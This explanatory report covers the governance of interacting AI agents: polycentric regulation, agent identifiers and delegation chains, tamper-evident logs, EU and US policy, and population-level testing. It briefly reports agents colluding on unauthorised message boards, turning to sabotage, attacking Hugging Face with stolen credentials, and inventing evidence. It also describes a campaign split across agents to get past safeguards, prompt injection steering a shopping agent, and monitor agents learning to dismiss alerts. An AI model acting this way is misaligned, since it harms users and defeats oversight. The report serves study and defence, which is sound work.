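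One instrument at one hub is still unlikely to be enough. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the reason, his law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a controller is trying to keep a result steady against disturbances, and any given response leads to a different result for each disturbance. The number of different results then cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With three responses to twelve disturbances, even the best choices leave at least four different results. Getting the same result every time takes at least twelve responses.

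Agents that work in ordinary language can misbehave in more ways than any rulebook lists. Under Ashby's law, a regulator has two options. It can reduce the variety of what agents do, for example by having deployers restrict them to fixed procedures and structured messages. Reid and colleagues present this as one option for organisations whose agents face the open web, and give the example of an agent at Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, that helps customers choose from a catalogue. Agents restricted in this way can do much less. Alternatively, the regulator can increase the variety of responses by leaving decisions to platforms and deployers, which see the details. The law sets only a minimum for that variety, so a platform with many possible responses can still pick the wrong one.

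### Many authorities instead of one

*Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) describes a polycentric system as one with several authorities at different scales, each of which makes rules within its own domain with considerable independence. Delegating to many parties may seem likely to cause confusion. Critics made the same objection in the 1950s to American urban areas served by dozens of small governments, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career testing it.

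Her group compared police departments and never found a large one that outperformed smaller ones in the same urban area at direct services to the public. In another study of 80 areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Radio communication and crime laboratories, however, worked more efficiently where a few producers supplied everyone. A similar division might suit the regulation of agents. A marketplace is best placed to judge its own reviews, but it would make little sense for each one to build its own system of agent identifiers.

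Ostrom thought small authorities needed larger ones to deal with parties that refuse to contribute, "local tyrants" and unfair discrimination. Reid and colleagues use "polycentric" for something weaker, in which deployers on the open web adopt common standards voluntarily and nobody can compel the rest. Ostrom's evidence also comes mostly from small and medium-sized groups of people, whose cooperation depended on their ability to earn a reputation. Without identifiers that others can check, AI agents lack this mechanism, because an agent that cheats one counterparty can approach the next under a new name.

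### Who can act at each tier

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them, which depends on the governance tier. Under singular governance, the deploying organisation can apply all of them. Under federated governance, each deployer controls its own agents, and the shared framework has to provide the remaining controls. An agreement can set out duties, divide liability and specify how disputes are settled, while common infrastructure enforces message formats and is used to monitor all the agents. A regulator with a complaint about a marketplace should therefore write to its operator as well as to the sellers.

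In open environments, a deployer can do little except treat every counterparty as untrusted, limit its own agent and support voluntary standards. But organisations choose whether to operate there, and a regulator can influence that choice. For instance, it could allow banks' agents to move customers' money only where shared rules apply. Keeping high-stakes agents out of an open environment is likely to be easier than governing the environment, although customers may still bring their own agents.

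Some problems are currently nobody's responsibility. No party has the authority to issue and withdraw identities for every agent on the open web. No single operator can halt a failure spreading across several platforms, and Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. Companies tend not to disclose the failures they discover, and some harms result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The Gradient Institute describes these gaps without recommending policies. Pressure on a developer or a marketplace will not produce an emergency stop that works across platforms, because neither has authority beyond its own services. A legislature or a standards body would have to create that authority, and Reid and colleagues expect doing so to be easier now than after large populations of agents are established.

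A plan published in September 2026 takes up several of the same gaps. It came out of a workshop in Paris that the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, held with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five actions:

- **Identify:** develop standard agent identifiers, registries of models and other infrastructure for tracing responsibility.
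- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** observe agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
- **Report:** find and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set to reward responsible behaviour.

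No single party could carry out all five actions. Developers can test their models in groups before release, but only platforms can watch agents from different companies interact. Deployers know the most about their own incidents but also have the most reason not to report them. A government can support the last action without a new law by refusing to buy agents that lack an identifier. On 10 September, the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar on the plan, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still included the question of which actors are best placed to do what.

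### A flooded consultation

Suppose a ministry opens a six-week public consultation on where companies may build wind farms. It expects 2,000 responses and gets 400,000. Nearly all come from agents that read earlier responses on the ministry's website and reword their arguments. Some of these agents act for residents who wanted help with a letter, but most act for a few campaigners, and officials cannot tell which agents act for whom.

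Something similar happened before language-model agents existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student who used automated software. Three companies that had supplied fake comments agreed to pay a total of more than $4 million four years after the consultation.

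That delay is a good reason not to rely on pursuing deployers. Developers could train models to refuse to write consultation responses, but this would also stop residents who struggle with formal letters from responding, and the campaigners could switch to an open-weight model. A cloud provider would struggle to tell an agent that writes to a ministry from one that books hotels. The agents fill in an ordinary web form and make no payments, so changing A2A or putting pressure on payment providers would not affect them.

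The best place to apply pressure is the consultation website. Every response has to pass through this one site, so changing it affects all of the network that matters for this harm. The ministry can make a change within days and reverse it if something goes wrong.

One option is to have each person prove once that they are real and to link all their responses to that proof, including any written by agents. Reid and colleagues call this proof of personhood. If one campaigner's agents sent 50,000 responses, officials would see that they all came from one person. The effect would have been large on Moltbook, where the average owner had dozens of accounts. But such checks usually require official documents, a phone number or a bank card, and Reid and colleagues note that they are hard to scale. They would also put off people who lack documents or have reason to fear giving their names.

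The ministry could avoid most of these costs by changing how it reads the responses. A Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to influence a process, is useful where the number of voices counts. A consultation exists to gather facts and arguments, so officials can announce beforehand that the number of responses won't count, then group those that make the same point and consider each point once. Campaigners would then gain nothing from repetition. In Meadows's ranking, this is a much deeper change than limiting the number of responses.

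Officials would lose a rough measure of how many people hold each view, but a survey of randomly chosen residents would give them a better one. Agents might also start inventing thousands of different points, and the ministry would then have to ask for evidence or limit responses per person after all. It still makes sense to start with the change that excludes nobody.

### Pressure on developers

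The website would be a poor place to apply pressure if the problem came from a flaw in a model that half of all agents used. Only the developer could fix the model itself, and the European Union now has considerable power over developers.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have until August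 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

A code of practice helps developers show that they comply. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) welcome it as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of agents interacting, but consider it only part of what is needed. They work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which campaigns for such measures.

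The Commission's powers apply to models and their developers, but the harm may arise from interactions between agents. In the ambulance experiment, the Commission could have tested either model alone and found nothing wrong. A recall would be a drastic response because it would also stop thousands of harmless services. Demanding information about how a developer tests its models together would be more proportionate and easier to reverse.

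It is also not obvious what regulators should ask developers to train for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends teaching models to cooperate while reducing collusion, coercion and deception. Yet OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised message boards arose from training in which some agents were allowed to cooperate. Teaching models to cooperate may therefore make collusion, coercion and deception harder to reduce.

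The United States has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

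The accord could help with networks inside a single company. An outside auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 might have learned about the message board that one team had seen, and told the people running the next tests. The accord would help much less with networks that span companies, because the firms that deploy agents have not signed it. The only sanction for a signatory that breaks its word is embarrassment, which public campaigns can increase.

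### Ways around, and the power of gatekeepers

Open-weight models weaken pressure on developers the most. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot alter or recall their copies, so a regulator can impose effective conditions only before release. Cloud providers also lose some control, because people can run smaller models on their own machines. The consultation website, however, works the same way whichever model wrote a response.

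Self-hosted agents cause a related problem even when their model is not open-weight. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identifiers to the agents they host, while self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. A marketplace could let unidentified agents read its listings but not post or buy. That would protect the marketplace but not address harm among unidentified agents elsewhere.

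Deployers can also move to a country with weaker rules. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz use shipping as a model for agents, because ships broadcast their identity, position and speed as they cross between jurisdictions. But shipowners avoid stricter rules by registering vessels in countries with light regulation, and some crews that carry sanctioned oil switch off or falsify their tracking signals.

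Under an agreement reached in Paris in 1982, European maritime authorities inspect foreign ships that call at their ports and can detain unsafe ones, wherever the owner registered them. The AI Act similarly covers developers anywhere in the world that offer models in the EU. This approach works when companies would lose too much by leaving the market. Small countries have less bargaining power, which is one reason to act jointly. Ostrom makes a similar argument about taxation, that larger jurisdictions leave the wealthy fewer places to avoid paying their share.

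The power of gatekeepers is harder to deal with, because the qualities that make a party useful to a regulator also let it treat others unfairly. Such a party touches much of the network, has few rivals and is difficult to bypass. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing leaked American diplomatic cables, although no court had ordered them to. A marketplace that decides which agents may enter could likewise shut out a rival's shopping agent and call it a safety measure. Reid and colleagues set market failures aside and treat a platform that introduces its own agents as one more participant, even though the platform also writes the rules.

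A regulator that gives a platform such a role can require it to publish its criteria, apply them to its own agents and give reasons when it excludes someone. An independent body should hear appeals, and the power should expire unless the regulator renews it. How much of this is necessary depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A seller whose agent is wrongly shut out of a marketplace can be compensated for lost sales, but a resident wrongly excluded from the wind farm consultation may have no second chance to be heard before construction begins.

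## Identifying agents and tracing what they did

A marketplace that shuts out a seller's agent can explain why to the seller only if it knows whose agent it was. Often it can't know, because many people give an agent their own passwords. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* (2026) mentions a man with Estonian digital residency who has Anthropic's Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts, and who only occasionally enters a security code himself. A submission to the US government from the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for signing in to websites, points out that an agent using a person's credentials looks like that person in every log. If something goes wrong, investigators cannot tell whether the person or the agent did it.

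An agent identifier is a checkable label that links an agent to its principal or deployer. It lets the agent act under its own name and with only some of its principal's permissions.

### Issuing, checking and cancelling an identifier

Suppose the man who wants a quiet washing machine uses a company's shopping agent. The company is the deployer and also issues the identifier. When he sets the task, the company's software creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The agent's software signs messages with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check those signatures but not to produce them. The company then signs a short statement containing a unique number for the agent, the agent's public key, the company's name, permission to buy one washing machine for up to £500, and an expiry time one hour later.

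*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists what else such a statement could include, such as past incidents, safety test results and which other agent started this one. The paper proposes identifying each instance of a system (roughly, one chat session with one user) rather than each product, since an attacker may have hijacked one session and not another. The statement need not name the man, since the company can keep his name and disclose it only to an authority entitled to ask for it.

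*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), industry guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, would also tie the identifier to a signature of the agent's current code and model. If the company replaced the model, the old identifier would stop matching, and the old model's good record could not carry over to the new one.

According to Chan and colleagues, the marketplace has to establish four things before dealing with the agent: that nobody altered the statement on the way, that the company really wrote it, that it belongs to this agent, and that the company is trustworthy. The company's signature establishes the first two. If somebody changes £500 to £5,000, the signature no longer matches. To check that the statement belongs to this agent, the marketplace can ask the agent to sign a random number with the private key, which a thief who has copied only the statement cannot do.

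No calculation can show that the organisation vouching for an agent is trustworthy. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a design in which an agent's home organisation confirms to outsiders that the agent exists, but this only helps if they trust the organisation. Web browsers have the same problem with the certificates used to show that a website is genuine, so they rely on lists of approved issuers. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these issuers, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on Google users in Iran. Browsers accepted the false certificates until their makers removed DigiNotar from the lists, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

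The company can cancel an identifier in two ways. The first is to publish a list of cancelled numbers or answer queries about them. This works quickly, but the marketplace has to check each time, and if it queries the company directly, the company learns where the man shops. The second is to let the identifier expire. That takes up to an hour, long enough for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face to exchange hundreds of messages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking an agent's identity at every critical operation. A marketplace might accept an unexpired statement while the agent browses and query the company before taking payment.

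### Passing authority from one agent to another

The shopping agent may leave delivery to another company's booking agent, which may ask a van firm's agent for a time slot. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program use an account on another service, can express that one party acts for another. OAuth does not fully cover an agent that delegates to a second, which calls a third, so it can become unclear who authorised what.

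Authority should shrink each time an agent passes it on. The man allows his agent £500 for a washing machine and its delivery. His agent gives the booking agent his address and permission to spend £40 on delivery. The booking agent gives the van firm's agent the address and no permission to spend. Each agent signs what it passes on and attaches the statement it received, and the recipient's software refuses any permission larger than the one before it. If a delivery bill for £60 arrives, the signed limit shows at which step the limit was exceeded. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that specifications for carrying permissions along such a chain are still being developed.

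Such links also help when one agent creates many others. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent starts a separate agent for every person in an influence campaign. If each new agent's identifier points back to the original agent, an investigator who catches one of them can find the source of them all.

A valid chain still does not prove that the man wanted the result. A prompt injection hidden in a listing could steer his agent to the wrong machine, and every signature would be correct. Having him approve each step may not prevent this, because NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login requests until a tired user accepts one.

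### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An investigator who arrives a month later needs records from the shopping company, the marketplace, the booking company and the van firm. Any of them might have edited its log by then. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

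An organisation could still recalculate its log from the altered entry onwards. To prevent this, the organisations regularly send each other their latest fingerprints. Each organisation also signs its own entries, so it cannot later disown them and nobody else can add entries in its name. The entries can stay private until an investigator needs them, because a fingerprint does not reveal what it was calculated from.

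This makes changes visible, but a company can still write a false entry in the first place or leave one out. Handovers provide a partial check, since each should appear in two logs. If the shopping company recorded a request that the booking company's log lacks, the investigator knows where to start asking. The agents should not be able to edit the logs.

Even honest organisations lose records. Suppose that each keeps a usable record 90% of the time and that their failures are independent. (The 90% is an assumption, not a measurement.) An investigator can trace a four-step chain completely only if all four records survive:

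0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

With eight steps, the share of chains that could be traced in full is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so more than half would have a gap. Tracing 90% of eight-step chains would require each organisation to keep usable records 98.7% of the time.

Sharing copies may be easier. If each organisation deposits a copy of its entries with one other, and each keeps the entries it holds 90% of the time, both copies of a step are lost only 1% of the time. An investigator can then trace 96% of four-step chains and 92% of eight-step chains.

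The calculation becomes unreliable if organisations use the same logging software, because one fault could then destroy all the records at once, including copies. If records were always lost together, chains of any length would be traceable 90% of the time, which is better than 43%. But the gaps would all occur at the same time, perhaps during the disruption that investigators most wanted to understand.

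### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST's work on agent identity began in earnest in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, they asked how organisations should issue and cancel agents' keys, how an agent can prove its authority, and whether an identity should last for one task or longer. They also asked how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. NIST received more than 600 responses.

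In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens (the digital passes that programs present to each other) from theft and misuse. On 27 October it published ten design principles for AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

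NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The final product will be a non-binding guide with working examples.

NIST's original plan focused on agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST has since added consumer uses, but it concedes that companies have little or no control over the identity of customers' agents and may struggle to tell them from humans. The standards are therefore more advanced under singular governance, where one organisation already has authority over every agent, than in open environments, where outsiders most need them.

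### Agents at the checkout

Agent identification has advanced faster in payments, probably because merchants and banks already share rules and somebody loses money when a transaction goes wrong. Mastercard's Agent Pay identifies an agent when it pays. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, identifies the agent earlier, while it is still browsing. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a directory of approved agents' public keys. Each signature applies to one website and soon expires, so a thief cannot reuse it elsewhere.

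Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, adds evidence of what the customer wanted. The customer signs a "mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price, and in a dispute the bank can compare it with what the agent bought. This partly addresses a concern reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov, speaking at an industry conference in 2026, was concerned about agents that can show a valid login when nobody has verified what they were supposed to do. But a mandate for "a quiet washing machine under £500" would not have protected the man in the example, because the machine he got met those conditions on paper.

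At the same conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, which help customers recover their money afterwards.

### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that it would be the first country to give AI agents official digital identities. Under the plan, described in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), a person or company could, for instance, restrict an agent to viewing data or let it make payments up to a set limit.

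Under the draft law, people can register an "agent code" in a central database, where others can look up whom an agent acts for. The government first intended to let companies register agents and to let one person register several, but by late October it proposed to start with only private individuals, who could register one agent each.

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also prove its identity as securely as a person can with the national ID card. If people gave all their permissions to something less secure, the whole system would become weaker. The national IT industry association supported the bill's general direction but wanted certainty that the person remains responsible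 for what the agent does. No ministry approved the bill by the deadline.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that registration would be voluntary and that the state could abandon the plan cheaply if no technical solution emerged. She wanted the law in place first so that the lack of one wouldn't delay the technology, and hoped the amendments would reach parliament by early November.

Ansper has the better argument on security. A register without strong proof of identity could do harm if services came to trust a code that anybody could copy. Vahtras is right that a small, voluntary trial is easy to reverse, but its size also limits what regulators could learn. They would learn little about federated networks because the trial would not include companies' agents, and a person who uses three agents could register only one.

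A limit of one code per person would be most useful where one person tries to pose as many people, as in the wind farm consultation. But registration is voluntary, so a campaigner could avoid the limit by leaving the agents unregistered, unless public bodies also limited requests from unregistered agents.

### The EU's mark on AI-made content

The European Union has started by requiring AI output, rather than agents, to be identifiable. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required companies that offer systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine for larger companies as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts tools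 that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

Text can be marked with a watermark, which is a slight statistical preference for certain words that a detector can find but a reader does not notice. Short texts contain too few words for this to work well. The Act has no exception for them, but a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, does not require watermarks on texts below 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). The forty reviews that called the washing machine quiet were only a few lines each, so the code would not require a watermark on any of them.

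Even a perfect mark would show only that an AI system wrote a review, not whose agent posted it. Chan and colleagues note that a watermark could carry an identifier, but the Act does not require one. Someone who wants to hide the mark can reword the text with an open-weight model that adds no watermark. The marking duty also does not cover purchases, price changes or deleted files, because these are actions rather than content.

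### Privacy, small users and those who refuse

If the man's agent used the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of him. A seller's agent that had learned that this buyer pays extra for products described as "quiet" could also recognise the identifier and raise the price. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and others, warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

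Using a new identifier for every purchase would protect him, but also any agent that cheats one seller after another. A reasonable compromise is to give each shop a different identifier that stays the same from visit to visit, while the issuer keeps the list that connects them. Investigators could then trace a cheating agent across shops, but the issuer would hold a detailed record of the man's life and would need strict rules about who may see it.

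Requiring identifiers can also exclude people who run an agent on their own computer and have no company to vouch for it. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without identifiers, perhaps allowing them fewer financial transactions. Secure web connections are an encouraging precedent. They became normal without a central authority enforcing them, because browsers and search engines pushed websites to adopt them. Small sites could afford to comply once a non-profit organisation, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates in 2015. A regulator that wants marketplaces to require agent identifiers should first make sure at least one issuer charges nothing and accepts self-hosted agents.

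Malicious actors will not volunteer for any of these measures. A service that deals only with agents can turn away any that lack an identifier, but on a website that also serves people, an unidentified agent can claim to be a person. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* (2026), John Fiske, who chairs an industry group on identity risk, calls such impersonation one of the biggest dangers. To prevent it, the website would have to check its human visitors too, with the same drawbacks as in the wind farm consultation.

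Agents can also gain access with stolen credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials for its systems and shared access information with each other, so some of their requests may have looked legitimate. Identifiers will therefore probably help more with resolving accidents among law-abiding companies than with stopping criminals. They are still valuable, because the victim of a malfunctioning agent can find out whom to call to have it switched off.

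### When every identified agent behaved lawfully

Identifying the parties could not have prevented the rise in margins at German petrol stations, because the harm came from how the stations' pricing programs responded to each other. It was already clear which station had set which price, since the stations stood at known addresses under their owners' names and drivers could read the prices from the road.

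The same is true of the washing machine. If every agent has a valid identifier and all the logs survive, the records identify everyone involved but do not show that anyone broke a rule. The records alone cannot settle whether any of those involved should still compensate the buyer, which is a question of legal fault.

With well-kept records, an investigator can trace how the harm came about and see that forty apparently independent reviews all go back to one unsupported word in a listing. The marketplace can then change how it displays reviews. If agents' identifiers include the underlying model, the marketplace can also work out what share of its buyers' agents run on the same model and might make the same mistake on the same day.

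## Testing and monitoring whole populations of agents

A marketplace operator who knows which agents share a model can tell where a common mistake could start, but someone has to run the agents together to find out whether they would make it.

### What a single-agent test misses

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) measured how far a group's behaviour can depart from that of its members acting alone. They used copies of a small language model as security monitors that either escalated an alert to a human or dismissed it. Two of the alerts were almost identical. In one, a minor log record was missing, and in the other it had arrived late and matched the other records. When the model judged the alerts alone, it had a 39% chance of dismissing the first and a 34% chance of dismissing the second.

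The researchers then ran 12 copies together. They paired the agents at random, promised them points for matching their partner's choice and let each remember its last five encounters. The group dismissed one alert 28 percentage points more often than the other, whereas the lone agent had dismissed that alert 4 points less often. When the evidence was clear, the group behaved much like the single agent. These results suggest that single-agent tests are least reliable for borderline decisions, although the agents here had explicit instructions to conform.

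The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." People can also exploit this deliberately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions a hacking group that divided a campaign among several agents to get past safeguards. An agent that would refuse the whole campaign may accept one piece of it that looks harmless.

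### Building a population test

Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen if agents did most of the buying and selling on the marketplace that sold the washing machine. The test's organisers first choose buyers' agents in roughly the proportions customers use them, and record the exact version of each. They also need counterparties, such as sellers' agents and agents that write reviews.

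Tests should place each agent both in the majority and among a few newcomers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used both arrangements. Placing an agent in the majority tests whether its way of cooperating survives when a few others behave differently, while making it a newcomer tests whether it can adapt to conventions it did not set.

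The agents then need goals that conflict, as they would in a real market. Buyers' agents look for a low price, sellers' agents for a high margin, and reviewers' agents have a quota to fill. According to the trade-press report *When AI Agents Clash*, Anthropic tried a harsher version by putting three of its Claude agents into one software project with incompatible instructions. Anthropic warned that agents in shared spaces can quickly turn to sabotage.

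After a run in which everything works, the organisers repeat it with faults, such as a delayed message or a wrong price. They then add hostile agents, a few more each time, because the naming game suggests that these agents may have no effect until there are enough of them. Next, they remove the hostile agents to see whether the market recovers. When Magistrali and Shani removed their attackers, the remaining agents' average behaviour returned close to its earlier level, but all four groups later relapsed into dismissing nearly everything for a time.

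Some problems take time to develop. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes 100 agents running an economy for 26 simulated weeks. The software recorded every transaction and kept the total amount of money fixed, so the researchers could audit what happened to prices, wages and wealth.

The population should also grow in steps, because a network can cross a threshold as it grows. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) recommends this to guard against AI populations that begin to grow by themselves, a more extreme danger than a badly functioning market. Its mathematical model implies that this growth begins at a smaller population size when the agents are more capable.

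Finally, the organisers measure results for the whole market, including what buyers paid, how many got a quiet machine and how many honest sellers stayed in business. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) similarly recommends tracking whether agents attract and keep users over time, instead of scoring each on a single task. The organisers should write down beforehand what will count as a failure, because otherwise they can explain away almost any result.

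### How many runs are enough

Suppose customers bring 50 agent products to the marketplace. They can form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2) and 19,600 groups of three (50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6). Some failures happen only when three agents interact, as when a seller's agent makes a false claim, a reviewer's agent repeats it and a buyer's agent relies on it.

Even for one group, a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the group fails with probability *p* in each run, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this is 5% when *p* is about 1%. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. In a market with 10,000 such interactions a day, that rate would mean about 100 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about 30,000 clean runs.

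Testing every group of three agents 300 times would take 5.88 million runs. A tester can instead draw groups at random, in proportion to how often they meet in the live market. If 300 such runs produce no failures, they put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate across all the traffic. But random draws easily miss a rare combination. If exactly one of the 1,225 pairs always fails, and all pairs meet equally often, 300 draws will miss it 78% of the time.

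Sorting the products by model helps. If all 50 run on three model families, a group of three products can combine those families in only ten ways. A tester could start with those ten combinations, then add products whose tools or instructions differ.

These calculations assume independent runs. Agents within a run affect each other, so a run with 400 agents is one observation of the network, not 400. At the same level of confidence, a failure that does not appear in five runs could still occur in up to 45% of runs, and a single run without the failure rules out almost nothing. *Emergence World* (2026) compares five simulated worlds of ten agents over 15 days, four with a single model and one with a mixture, and presents one representative run of each. This comparison can show what may happen in a mixed population, but it is weak evidence that the mixture caused the outcome.

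### Results from markets, contests and a live platform

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, is among the most detailed tests so far. It simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with live music, and the agent had to find a business, ask questions and pay. The researchers measured the total value of the needs that the purchases met, minus what customers paid. A meal that lacked a required dish or the live music counted as worthless.

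When a perfect search tool gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible score. When the agents wrote their own searches, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

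An agent that accepts a decent first offer looks efficient in a test with one buyer and one seller, but in a market full of such agents, businesses gain more by answering quickly than by cutting prices or improving their food. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each experiment five times with invented businesses, and the agents could not learn from earlier deals. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may wait and compare offers.

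In 2024, Smith and colleagues ran a contest to test how well AI agents cooperate with strangers. It used Concordia, software in which agents act out situations in words. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, for situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. The organisers scored the agents on 14 situations that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly outperformed a simple baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

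Several participants had scored much higher on the practice situations. The organisers suspect these teams fitted their agents to the practice material, which is a good reason for a regulator to keep part of any official test secret.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents had been acting for their users for weeks. Harmful messages spread from agent to agent, and false claims grew as other agents joined in. One false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented supporting evidence. Attackers took control of the process agents used to check information, and long chains of agents hid where an attack had started. The researchers could not reproduce any of these effects with an isolated agent. A small share of the agents adopted protective habits that limited how far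 attacks spread, but the researchers consider defence an open problem.

### Regulators' sandboxes and joint tests

Regulators already run controlled trials of new technology. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a regulatory sandbox in which firms try new products on a limited number of real customers. In 2025 it added AI Live Testing, which lets firms such as Monzo, NatWest and Santander work with the regulator while they test AI systems in real conditions.

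Unlike most simulations, such trials include impatient customers, incomplete records and employees who have to deal with complaints, but they mostly leave out other firms' agents. Suppose that five banks each test an agent that moves savings to whichever account pays the most. Every trial covers 1,000 customers and goes well. A year later five million people use these agents, one bank lowers its rate, and most of its deposits leave within minutes. None of the trials could have revealed this danger, because 1,000 customers hold only a small share of a bank's deposits. The FCA also cannot cause a panic among real customers to test how their agents would respond.

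It could do so in an artificial market to which all five banks connected their agents. The Bank of England has run a comparable exercise with human decision-makers. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, around 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to a sudden market shock, and the Bank worked out how their responses would combine. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Each firm could have discovered this mismatch only by comparing its plans with everyone else's.

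Firms can test their agents together without exposing trade secrets. Each firm can keep its model and instructions on its own computers and connect its agent through the protocol it uses in live business, so the host of the test sees only messages and transactions. A firm might submit a more cautious agent than the one it sells, but the host could check for this if each agent had an identifier tied to its code and model. Methods for such tests are still immature, and Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the missing capabilities on which other safeguards depend.

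### How well simulated counterparties stand in for real ones

When outside firms refuse to take part, testers have to simulate their agents. They can do this cheaply by having one model play many characters, but *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) points out that varying the characters does not vary the underlying model. A hundred shoppers with different ages and tastes may all make the same mistake if one model plays them. The paper also notes that researchers have done little to systematically check simulated people against real ones.

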